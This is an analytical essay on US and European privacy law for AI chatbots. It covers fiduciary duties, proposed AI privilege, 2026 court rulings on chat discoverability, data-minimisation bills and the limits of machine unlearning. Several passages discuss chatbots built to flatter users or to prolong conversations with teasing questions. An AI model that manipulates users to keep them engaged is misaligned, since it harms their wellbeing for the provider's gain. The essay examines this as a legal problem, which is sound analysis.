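Congress has considered both ideas. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill that would have made online services fiduciaries for their users, but it expired when that Congress ended weeks later. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 included a title headed "Duty of Loyalty", though much of that title consisted of specific limits on data. The bill passed a House committee but never reached a vote of the full House.

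### Khan and Pozen's objections

The most influential criticism is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, who teaches law at Columbia. They agree that the large platforms do harm that calls for legal intervention, but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right remedy.

In *Symposium*, a blog post introducing the article, Khan and Pozen write that Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company's shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. They add that most doctors and lawyers don't have this problem.

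Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, defended Balkin's model in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). He seems right that a company can legally owe duties to both users and shareholders. Directors may not break the law to raise profits, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, just as tax and safety laws do. Listed fund managers have shareholders and already owe fiduciary duties to their clients. But a legal duty doesn't remove the incentive to be disloyal, and a company that profits from disloyalty will look for the least loyal conduct that courts tolerate.

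Advertising strengthens that incentive. Khan and Pozen observe that only advertisers paid Facebook, so it had little economic reason to put users first. They could not see how to resolve the conflict in users' favour without dismantling the advertising business, a step Balkin had explicitly ruled out. ChatGPT is a mixed case because only some of its users see ads. A duty that allowed ads based on conversations would do little for the users who see them, and a duty that forbade such ads would in effect ban a business model, which a legislature could do directly.

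They also argue that Facebook is nothing like a doctor, because it offers no professional judgement and provides access to a communications network, which doesn't require large amounts of personal data. This objection is much weaker for chatbots. ChatGPT gives individual advice, and it can't say anything useful about the headaches without knowing about them. But it doesn't need to train on the message or use it to choose ads, so those uses still look more like Facebook's.

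Another objection concerns consent. A client normally understands and approves the basic terms of the relationship, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it collected data to classify their interests. Many chatbot users also do not know that companies may train on their chats.

A duty of loyalty has a weakness that its supporters need to fix, because fiduciary law often lets the beneficiary agree to a conflict of interest. Erickson's definition of loyalty, for example, prohibits self-dealing "without the beneficiary's consent". If clicking "Accept" counted as that consent, a company could escape the duty with a screen that users already ignore. A statute would have to specify which uses nobody can agree to, and require affirmative consent for the rest.

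Khan and Pozen think the constitutional advantage is probably illusory, given how the Supreme Court has treated free speech. Their broadest worry is that lawmakers will adopt the fiduciary label, feel they have dealt with the problem, and leave the platforms' market power and business models alone. The Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies*, which promoted their article, noted that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had appeared to endorse the idea in an interview. He may not have expected it to hurt Facebook's business much.

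That worry is reasonable, but the idea doesn't seem to have displaced stronger rules for chatbots so far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* finds that state bills in 2026 often include both rules on data and limits on designing chatbots to maximise use.

### The argument for chatbots

Solove's TeachPrivacy post discusses a remark by Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." OpenAI and Anthropic had recently made the comparison with doctors more literal by launching features that analyse people's medical records and give personalised advice. Farahany objects that people are moving their trust from accountable institutions to systems whose makers expressly refuse accountability.

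Solove agrees and wants to regulate these companies as information fiduciaries, especially when people use AI for healthcare or therapy. He also emphasises that fiduciary law can hold outsiders liable for helping to break a confidence. In *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), a federal court in Ohio held that an insurance company could be liable for inducing a doctor to betray a patient's confidence. A similar rule for chatbots could make a data broker or an insurer liable for persuading a company to share chats. This would add to current law, because a promise in a privacy policy binds only the company that made it.

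Erickson, a researcher at Vassar College, bases the duty on the product's design. A company that builds a chatbot to seem attentive and understanding, and to advise on every part of a person's life, invites the kind of trust people give a professional, so it should accept some of a professional's obligations. Critics may object that a chatbot is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that the law can impose the duty on the company that designs and runs the chatbot.

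Under Erickson's proposal, a chatbot would put users' wellbeing before keeping them engaged, admit uncertainty, and sometimes challenge what they want to do. It could still give adults information about risky products such as vapes, with a warning. He concedes that it will be hard to decide which harms a chatbot should prevent and which it should leave to the user.

Erickson's treatment of conflicts of interest is less convincing. If payday lenders had funded a chatbot company, its chatbot would have to reveal this to someone asking about small-business loans, unless the company removed the conflict or the chatbot declined to answer. Removing the conflict is by far the safest option, because disclosing it can backfire, as disclosure did in the experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Erickson also suggests that chatbots ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation,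 but people would soon answer that question without thinking.

### Three hard cases

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they haven't slept properly for months, and the company then shows them an ad for a sleep supplement. If the company's only duty is to avoid harm, the ad is acceptable as long as the supplement is safe and the ad is honest. If the company must act in the person's best interests, the ad is harder to justify, because it was chosen by auction and the highest bidder may not sell what would help most. A stricter duty would stop the company from profiting from what the person confided, even if the supplement worked, because the payment creates a conflict of interest, as it would for a doctor paid to promote the product to patients.

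Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has hit his wife and asks how to stop. Training on that conversation might help a later model answer others like him, and he may never be harmed by it. Hospitals review patients' records to improve care, so using what someone confides to improve a service isn't necessarily disloyal. If contractors read the chat under a promise of secrecy, the company can compare them to a clinic's staff. A general duty of loyalty or confidentiality might therefore permit both the training and the contractors' review, although many people would strongly object to them.

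The man's wife is in an even weaker position, because the company would owe its loyalty to him, and he could release it from confidentiality even though the secret is also hers. If she were in immediate danger, a strict duty of confidentiality could put her at greater risk. Therapists have limited duties to warn in such situations, and a law for chatbots would need a similar exception.

A duty of loyalty is more useful against a chatbot designed to prolong conversations. Asking how long a user's headaches have lasted may help the chatbot give better advice, but ending every reply with a teasing question may simply keep the user talking. An outsider often can't tell which purpose a question serves, but the company's records might show which results it rewarded during training. If the company's own tests found that a feature lengthened chats and left users worse off, a court could call keeping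 the feature disloyal without having to decide how long a conversation should be.

Such a case could take years, and the company would hold most of the evidence. A general duty is most useful against tricks nobody anticipated. A specific rule would give users and companies a clearer answer about practices lawmakers already know about, such as choosing ads based on what people confide or training on their chats.

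### Why therapy stays out of court

The U.S. Supreme Court gave its reasons for protecting therapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed a man in 1991 and then had about 50 counselling sessions with a social worker. The man's family sued her and asked for the session notes. When she and the social worker refused to hand them over, the trial judge told the jury it could assume the notes would have hurt her case. The jury awarded the family $545,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed that the notes were privileged.

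The majority reasoned that therapy works only if patients speak freely, and that the mere possibility of disclosure might stop them. It also thought courts would lose little evidence by recognising the privilege, because without it many patients would never make the damaging statements. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege. The court refused to let judges weigh a patient's privacy against the need for evidence case by case, since patients must know in advance whether their words will be protected.

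The privilege covered social workers as well as psychiatrists, partly because social workers treat many people who can't afford a psychiatrist. One could make the same argument for chatbots. The person with the headaches couldn't afford a specialist, and it seems unfair for a richer person's confidences to be safer.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that people had always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom had a privilege. He also asked how therapy had thrived before the privilege existed if patients needed that protection to speak honestly. The privilege harms people such as the dead man's family, who may lose a valid claim because they cannot get the evidence.

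His last point applies strongly to chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people use them without a privilege, though many don't realise that a court could obtain their chats. Their openness shows that they don't need a privilege to talk, but it might still protect them from the consequences of that mistake.

### Proposals for an AI privilege

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for conversations with AI to receive the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers. In 2026, Arizona's legislature considered a bill to do this, *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026). Its one operative sentence would have made a communication with an AI privileged if the same communication with a human professional would have been. The bill passed the House, but a Senate committee held it in March and it was dead by June (BillTrack50,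 2026).

The headache message combines a request for medical advice with remarks about money and marriage, so a court would have to decide whether the privilege covered all of it. The bill didn't mention crimes or threats, specify whether OpenAI could assert the privilege for its users, or stop the company from using the chats itself. The International Center for Law & Economics finds it hard to justify hiding a conversation from courts while the provider can examine it for training or advertising.

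Robbins, a law professor at American University, opposes any legal privilege for conversations with chatbots in *Against an AI Privilege*. He identifies four things that recognised privileges share: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a protected purpose such as getting legal advice, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing evidence. He finds none of them in these conversations. He also warns that people could run incriminating material through a chatbot to hide it, and that companies could use the privilege to avoid scrutiny of their products.

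Privilege poses a serious danger to scrutiny, because families and regulators may need chat logs to prove that a chatbot harmed someone. A privilege that belonged only to the user would reduce this problem, since the user could waive it. Robbins is less convincing when he treats the absence of a duty of secrecy as a reason against privilege, because a legislature could create that duty, although the human relationship would still be missing.

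He would prefer confidentiality laws for sensitive uses such as mental health support. These laws would restrict what the company could do with the chats, require independent audits, and let a judge allow access in serious cases. They would protect people less in court than a privilege would, but more everywhere else. That is probably a good trade for most people who confide in a chatbot, since few will ever face a lawsuit in which their chats matter.

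### What courts decided in 2026

On 10 February 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on whether chats with AI assistants could stay secret. In the better-known case, prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. FBI agents later found about 31 documents at his home that recorded these exchanges.

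Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. His written opinion, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), gave three reasons why lawyer-client privilege did not apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, though Rakoff thought this a closer question. Sending the chats to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

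Rakoff also rejected protection as "work product", meaning material prepared for a legal dispute. He thought this rule existed to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own. Heppner was convicted in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

Rakoff's second reason matters most for notice and consent. He said that Claude's users consent to the policy, and concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. So a document meant to inform users and protect their privacy helped the government read their chats. He cited the February 2025 version, which predates Anthropic's training on consumer chats by default.

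In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) accept the result but reject this part of the reasoning. They argue that Rakoff could have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not directed him. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms, yet storing a document there does not normally destroy privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar also cite a 2024 appeals court ruling that Google's terms did not end a user's reasonable expectation that his email was private from the government.

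They are right that the rule would be unfair in practice. Someone who can pay $50 to $150 an hour for a human interpreter can talk to a lawyer in confidence, while someone who uses an AI translator might lose the privilege because of terms they never read.

In the other February ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself. It held that such programs "are tools, not persons", so using one did not reveal her preparations to an opponent. A Colorado court took a similar view in March. In June, Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, blocked a subpoena that would have made OpenAI hand over the prompts of a New York man defending himself. She adopted the Colorado court's reasoning that people can expect some privacy from an AI tool even though they know a company stores their data.

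These cases might differ from Heppner's because people without lawyers have to do a lawyer's work themselves. That explanation fits less well in a Texas case where a company suing another had withheld ChatGPT conversations. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the judge read the conversations privately and then openly disagreed with *Heppner*. The ruling protected most of the chats, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* The firm counted at least eight opinions on AI and legal secrecy in about four months, none of them binding on other courts.

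None of the protective rulings would cover the headache message, because they concern material people prepared for a legal dispute. The person with the headaches only wanted advice about an illness.

### How chats become evidence

A Washington Post review found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they obtain.

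A teenager who was suing social media companies over his mental health had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a possible settlement. The companies' lawyers put the conversation into the court record. In Michigan, a salesman whose former employer was suing him had asked whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, and the employer cited the question to argue that he had tampered with evidence. The teenager's case shows how intrusive these searches can be, but a broad privilege would deny courts evidence like the salesman's question.

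People can also lose control of their chats in lawsuits they have nothing to do with. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes a January ruling that upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case brought by news organisations and others. OpenAI had to remove identifying information first, but this is imperfect protection for chats as detailed as the headache message.

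A duty of confidentiality would restrict what OpenAI discloses at its own discretion. The company would need a legal order or a defined exception, such as a credible threat to somebody's life. OpenAI already reports some threats to the police, and one report led to a Florida man's conviction for stalking and threatening his former girlfriend.

The duty would not let OpenAI refuse a valid court order. It also would not create a privilege, although it would supply one of the elements Robbins finds missing. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police, over four times as many as a year earlier. Most disclosures like these could presumably continue.

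Police can often get chats without going to the company. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that chats often reach criminal cases because people agree to let officers search their phones. A Missouri student did so after someone damaged 17 cars in a campus car park. Officers found that he had asked ChatGPT that night whether anyone could know it was him. Heppner's documents came from his own home, so a duty on Anthropic would not have kept them from the FBI.

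## Limits on collecting, keeping and using conversations

A company cannot leak a conversation it no longer has, hand it to the police or use it to choose an advertisement. Data minimisation rules therefore let a company collect, keep and use data only as needed for a purpose it has stated or the user has requested. The stricter rules apply regardless of what the user has agreed to.

### Why a rule might override agreement

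The best evidence for such rules comes from lending. The fee limits in the Credit CARD Act saved borrowers about 200 times the maximum that its disclosure could have saved, and they worked whether or not borrowers noticed them. A ban on using chats to choose ads would protect the person with the headaches in the same way, even if they were too frightened to read a notice.

It would also protect the wife and her mother, whose privacy the person has no right to waive, and help any company that wanted to behave well. At present, a company that gives up ads based on chats loses revenue, and most users cannot see how it differs from its rivals. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round of federal privacy*, adds that relying less on consent spares people and companies the friction of constant requests.

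These limits hurt people who would have agreed anyway and who lose a bargain they like. For ads, the loss looks small so far. OpenAI's ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August, or about 83 cents a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure is higher for the people who see ads, and it is growing, but OpenAI could replace part of the money with ads that aren't based on the conversation.

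Lawmakers also have to decide what people may not agree to, a decision they can avoid by relying on notice. If they choose badly, users can't opt out of the resulting rule.

### Two tests of what a company needs

Data minimisation laws use two tests. A disclosed-purpose rule limits a company to the data it needs for the purposes it has told people about, while a requested-service rule limits it to the data it needs to provide what the user asked for.

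Suppose two companies, Narrow and Broad, each receive the headache message. Narrow's privacy policy lists one purpose, answering users' questions. Broad's policy also lists improving its models, personalising its service and showing relevant ads.

| Use of the message | Narrow, disclosed-purpose rule | Broad, disclosed-purpose rule | Either company, requested-service rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
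| Training a model | No | Yes | No |
| Noting the shortage of money for later chats | No | Yes | Only if the user wanted it remembered |
| Choosing an ad | No | Yes | No |

The user typed the same words to both companies, but Broad is allowed to use them for three more purposes because its lawyers added a sentence to a document that hardly anyone opens. The disclosed-purpose rule therefore has the same weakness as notice and consent.

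Fitzgerald (2026) argues in *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn’t it* that such a rule encourages companies to list as many purposes as possible, in the broadest terms. She works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, but some enforcers agree with her. She quotes a 2024 report in which Connecticut's attorney general called his state's version of the rule an "exploitable standard".

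A disclosed-purpose rule would still bar Broad from collecting the user's contact list if none of the company's disclosed purposes required it. Broad would also have trouble justifying a use that its lawyers had not foreseen when they wrote those purposes.

A requested-service rule has to allow some uses that nobody requests, such as detecting fraud and keeping servers secure. According to Kerry, the federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 therefore listed permitted uses. Companies have a reason to lobby over that list. The 2022 bill let them use data they already held to improve the product they had collected it for, and a chatbot company could have argued that this covered training its models.

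### Europe, Maryland and Congress

Europe's GDPR, Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act and the SECURE Data Act, a federal bill from April 2026, use similar wording but allow quite different things.

| | Main limit | New uses | Health data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | "limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" | Must be compatible with the original purpose, unless the person consents or a law allows them | Needs a further ground, such as explicit consent |
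| Maryland | What is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service the consumer requested | Must fit a disclosed purpose, unless the consumer consents | Only what the requested service strictly needs; no sale |
| SECURE Data Act | What is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for each purpose disclosed to the consumer | Must fit a disclosed purpose, unless the consumer consents | Allowed with consent |

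Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies not only to disclose their purposes for collecting personal data but also to keep those purposes specified, explicit and legitimate. European regulators advised in 2013, under an earlier law with the same requirement, that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. Article 5 applies even when the user has consented. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not target advertising using all the personal data it had gathered, without any limit on time or type of data.

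Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, is the main American example of a requested-service rule. For ordinary data, however, the rule limits only collection. This does little to protect chatbot users, because OpenAI has to collect a message to answer it. After that, what the company may do with the message depends largely on the purposes it has disclosed, so a broad privacy policy might still let it train on a chat about holiday plans.

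The headache message should get more protection, because Maryland's stricter rule for health data covers use as well as collection and applies even when the user consents. But the law defines consumer health data as data that a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. A chatbot company could argue that the message falls outside this definition because the company uses it only to improve its model's writing. A court might well reject that argument, but a better definition would prevent it.

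The SECURE Data Act follows the model that Kerry says most states already use. In *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates welcomes the Act's minimisation clause as a curb on excessive collection and unanticipated secondary uses. That is fair for uses a company invents later, but the clause does little about the uses the company lists at the start.

The bill relies on consent to protect health data. Fitzgerald objects that companies could ask for consent to necessary and unnecessary uses together. She cites TikTok, which showed American users new terms in January 2026 with no button to disagree, so they had to accept the terms or delete the app.

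The bill would also override state laws that relate to its provisions, presumably including Maryland's. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* presents a single national standard as an advantage, and companies would find one law easier to follow than twenty. But people in Maryland would lose a limit that doesn't depend on their consent. Eleven Republicans sponsor the bill, which was still in a House committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026).

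### The People-First bill, clause by clause

The People-First Chatbot Bill, which Winters and colleagues revised in June 2026, relies less on the word "necessary". Most of its data clauses ban or limit a particular use.

| Subject | What the model bill would do | Can consent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Bar companies from using a chat log to decide whether to show an ad, choose one or customise it | No |
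| Sale | Bar companies from selling chat logs | No, though users can direct a company to pass on their data |
| Emotional profiling | Bar companies from inferring or using emotional traits beyond what a user's express request needs | No |
| Training on minors' data | Ban it for users the company knows, or should know, are under 18 | No, not even a parent's |
| Training on adults' data | Ban it by default | Yes, with affirmative consent |
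| Personal data from outside the chat | Let it shape answers only if an express request needs it | Consent is required as well |
| Other uses of children's data | Restrict them below an age of 13 or 18, which each legislature would choose | Yes, a parent's |
| Retention | Limit it to five years, unless the law requires longer | No |
| Government demands | Require a wiretap warrant | No |

Consent therefore survives mainly for training on adults' chats. One person's yes would still cover everything they had written about their wife's mother.

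The training clause also has a large exception, because the bill's definition of training excludes any adjustment that addresses an identified risk of harm to users. A company can therefore fix a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about suicide without first asking for consent from everyone whose chats reveal the fault. But OpenAI could also describe flattery as a risk of harm, and then train on chats from Project Lily without asking for consent.

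The bill also does not restrict human review. Its ban on sales exempts outside firms that process data for the company, so contractors could keep reading the headache message, which many people would mind more than the company using it to train AI.

The advertising clause covers the current conversation as well as stored ones, so OpenAI could no longer choose ads for ChatGPT the way it does now. The clause may also let ads into conversations about health. OpenAI uses software to recognise these conversations and keep ads out of them, but the clause forbids using a chat to decide whether to show an ad at all. OpenAI could put a randomly chosen ad under the headache message and would not be allowed to check the message first. An exception for withholding ads would solve this.

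A more serious gap is that the ban on sales covers chat logs but not conclusions drawn from them. The bill defines a chat log as what the user submits, what the chatbot answers, or a record of either. A label such as "probably short of money" is personal data under the bill but not obviously a chat log, so a company could argue that it may sell it. The clause on emotional profiling would cover some labels, though perhaps not one about income. The ban on sales should therefore extend to all personal data.

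The five-year limit on retention would mainly affect saved chats in ChatGPT and those of Gemini users who have chosen to keep theirs indefinitely. Anthropic's longest retention period for ordinary chats already fits within it. The limit has no exception for users who want a longer record. Someone with a chronic illness could download their old chats, but the company would have to delete its own copies after five years.

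The warrant clause sets a stricter standard than an ordinary search warrant. The federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), refers to the wiretap statute, under which investigators must normally explain why other methods have failed or would probably fail. The clause restricts only what governments can compel, so OpenAI could still report a threat voluntarily, although EPIC (2026), which helped write the model bill, describes the federal clause as stopping companies from giving chats to police without a warrant. The clause also doesn't appear to stop a private opponent in a lawsuit from demanding chats, or police from searching a phone.

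Both versions would forbid companies from telling users that their chats are confidential. That would prevent false reassurance under current law. But if a legislature later imposed a duty of confidentiality, it would have to repeal this clause before companies could tell users about the duty.

### Bills in progress

Democratic Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the federal version as H.R. 9619 on 9 July 2026. By then, legislators in seven states had introduced bills based on the same model, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026). Unlike the model, the federal bill includes a right to have chat logs and personal data deleted on request. Its profiling clause is weaker than the model's in one respect, because it bars companies from using certain profiles but not from creating them.

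H.R. 9619 was still before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9619 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). The committee also has the SECURE Data Act. Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027.

New Jersey's A5607 has made more progress. Three Assembly members introduced it on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention. On 17 November, Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It still has to pass the full Assembly and the Senate and get the governor's signature.

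The New Jersey bill generally limits retention to two years, so Anthropic would have to shorten its five-year period. A shorter limit reduces how much a thief or a court can obtain. If someone discusses their health with a chatbot once a month, a company that keeps every conversation for the full period will hold 60 of them under a five-year limit and 24 under a two-year limit.

However, users in New Jersey could sue only for actual damages and legal costs. The model bill would let users claim $5,000 for each violation of its data rules without proving a loss, and the federal bill up to $10,000. The difference matters because the person with the headaches would struggle to show that an ad chosen from their message had cost them any money. New Jersey's bill also includes civil penalties of $5,000 per violation, so its effect would depend largely on how keen public officials were to enforce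 it.

### Limits already in force

Utah has enacted some of the clearest limits, but only for mental-health chatbots. Since 7 May 2025, their suppliers may not sell or share users' identifiable health information and must disclose any advertising during a conversation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). Utah also bars suppliers from using what someone types to choose ads for other products, in much the same words as the People-First bill.

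The Utah law covers chatbots that suppliers present as therapy or that a reasonable person would take for therapy. It probably doesn't cover a question about headaches sent to a general assistant. Someone who tells both a therapy app and ChatGPT about their depression may therefore be protected by law in the first conversation but only by company policy in the second.

Many more states are considering rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in its latest count. An August edition (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws, some from 2025. New York has since restricted how chatbots behave with children, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in October.

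These totals are a poor measure of privacy legislation, because many of the bills concern other matters, such as age checks or reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Where proposals do include data rules, these range from general minimisation and encryption to bans on selling chat logs, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). A smaller group would restrict training on minors' data. A June proposal in Congress would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, according to *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

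### When memory is the service

A rule that limits companies to the data they need to provide a requested service works well for a shop, which needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel but doesn't need to know about their marriage. A general-purpose assistant might need almost any kind of personal information to help with a request. If the company also promises that the assistant will remember its users, it can argue that keeping their secrets is part of the service they requested.

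Suppose the person with the headaches turns on ChatGPT's memory to keep track of their symptoms. The dates and severity of the headaches are clearly necessary. The shortage of money may be useful because it affects which treatments the person can afford. The mother-in-law's illness seems irrelevant until the person asks, a month later, how to tell their wife. On the first evening, nobody could have reliably told which of these facts would be needed.

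The company could therefore widen the limit by describing its product as an assistant that knows everything about you, much as Broad did by adding purposes to its policy. One answer is to base the limit on what the user asked for rather than on how the company describes the product, as the People-First bill does with the phrase "express request".

That test could rule out most memories if each needed its own request. In the analysis that Taheri and colleagues cite, ChatGPT had created nearly all the memories without the user asking. Many people also like memory because they don't have to tell the assistant what to remember. But if switching memory on counted as a request for every memory, the test would hardly limit anything.

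The model bill also has an odd gap here. It restricts the use of personal data "other than input data" to shape answers, and everything the user has typed is input data. On a literal reading, the company could use a year of old conversations to shape answers without affirmative consent, but would need that consent to use a one-line summary its software had drawn from them.

European law defines necessity more strictly. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that relies on its contract with a user to justify using their data must show that the use is objectively indispensable to the service. The court doubted that personalised content on Facebook met that standard, because Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. An assistant that doesn't remember past conversations is a reasonable equivalent for someone who wants a recipe, but not for someone tracking an illness.

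Limiting what else a company does with a memory is easier than deciding which memories are necessary. A user's request to remember their headaches justifies storing that information for their later conversations, but not using it for training or advertising, or showing it to a contractor. OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' chats by default, which weakens the claim that a company must train on chats to maintain the service. A rule on separate uses would let people have an assistant with a long memory without letting the company use those memories however it likes.

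Some lawmakers consider chatbot memory a danger to young people. The Addictive Design Act, which Representative Becca Balint introduced in July, lists the storage and use of personal information from earlier conversations among potentially addictive features, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). The bill would bar companies from offering minors chatbots with such features. That would remove the risk, but a teenager with a chronic illness would also lose the useful option of a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

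### What changed under the GDPR

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) examined seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They found that after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, European firms reduced the data they stored by 26 per cent and the processing they did by 15 per cent, compared with similar American firms.

This is good evidence that a privacy law can reduce how much data companies hold. But the study measured only the volume of data, so the firms may have deleted old duplicates and kept the sensitive material. The GDPR also introduced many rules at once, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from data minimisation. The researchers estimate that the law cost firms the equivalent of a 20 per cent rise in the price of data.

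On websites, the effect was smaller and mostly temporary. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology firms more than 27,000 sites used for tasks such as measuring visits or placing ads. In the week after the law took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer of these firms for European visitors. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but sites still used fewer advertising firms, which regulators had watched most closely.

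Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which temporarily strengthened Google and Facebook. A similar rule for chatbots might also favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and already have years of conversations. Applying the limits to old chats as well as new ones would reduce that advantage.

Enforcement has been patchy. Noyb, a European privacy group, calculated from regulators' figures that about 1.3 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Not every case should, since some complaints are trivial and others end when the company fixes the problem. But a company that expects so small a chance of a fine might risk breaking a vague rule.

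France's regulator has enforced limits on retention. In 2022 it fined Discord, a chat and voice service, €800,000 for several breaches, including its lack of a written retention policy. Discord still had about 2.5 million French accounts that nobody had used for more than three years. Under the GDPR, the regulator had to argue that this was longer than necessary, whereas with a fixed limit such as New Jersey's two years, an inspector would only have to check the dates.

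### What deletion leaves in a model

Deleting a conversation log does not remove what a model has already learned from it. During training, software gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicts the next word, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The conversation has a small influence on many of these weights, but the model doesn't normally store it as a separate file that somebody could find and delete.

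The company cannot simply reverse that influence either, because each adjustment depends on the ones before it. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each training example. The headache message has the value 10, and the next user's chat has the value 4.

With the headache message: 0 → 5 → 4.5

Without it: 0 → 2

The message moved the weight by 5, but subtracting 5 from the final 4.5 gives −0.5, when the correct answer is 2. The message also changed how the next chat moved the weight, and in a real model it would affect every later adjustment.

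The certain way to remove the message is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes reducing the computation this takes by dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Companies generally train a single large language model on all their data, so they would have to design their models differently to use this method.

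Cheaper methods adjust a finished model so that it appears to have lost particular information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on texts such as news articles and books. With the methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21 per cent of the information that was meant to be removed. When the researchers compressed the models, a routine way of making them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent, because much of the information had been hidden rather than erased.

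The remaining risk is probably small for most people, because models are much more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times than a private message that appears once. Deleting the log is still worthwhile, because it keeps the log from contractors, thieves and courts, and out of the next model's training data.

H.R. 9619 would require companies to delete chat logs and personal data on request, but it doesn't address models already trained on them. Regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app that had misled its users, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from their pictures. European regulators advised in 2024 that they could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. Such orders strongly deter companies from breaking the law, but no regulator is likely to order a company to delete a model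 that a billion people use because one person has withdrawn consent.

A waiting period would suit that person better. If companies had to wait 60 days before training on a chat, someone who confided too much in a bad week could delete it while deletion would still remove it completely. Neither the People-First bill nor H.R. 9619 includes a waiting period.

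## Rules on how chatbots are built

A waiting period would help only people who regret a conversation and remember to delete it. Design rules apply before a conversation starts, because they govern how companies build chatbots that encourage people to confide and the servers that receive what they say.

Law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who later proposed a duty of loyalty with Neil Richards, argues in *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018) that the law should regulate how products are designed. He says privacy law concentrates on what companies do with data and largely ignores the products that collect it. Design influences what people reveal by signalling what a product does (a padlock icon suggests safety) and by making some actions easier than others (a buried setting discourages people from refusing). Because companies choose these features, Hartzog doesn't regard what users reveal as simply their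 own choice. He wants the law to discourage deceptive, abusive and dangerous design, much as it does for cars, by setting limits rather than telling engineers exactly what to build.

Snapchat, an app for sending photos that vanish after a few seconds, shows how strongly an app's design can shape what users believe. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving users, because recipients had easy ways to save the photos. A more candid privacy policy would probably have done little to correct the impression that the photos were gone for good.

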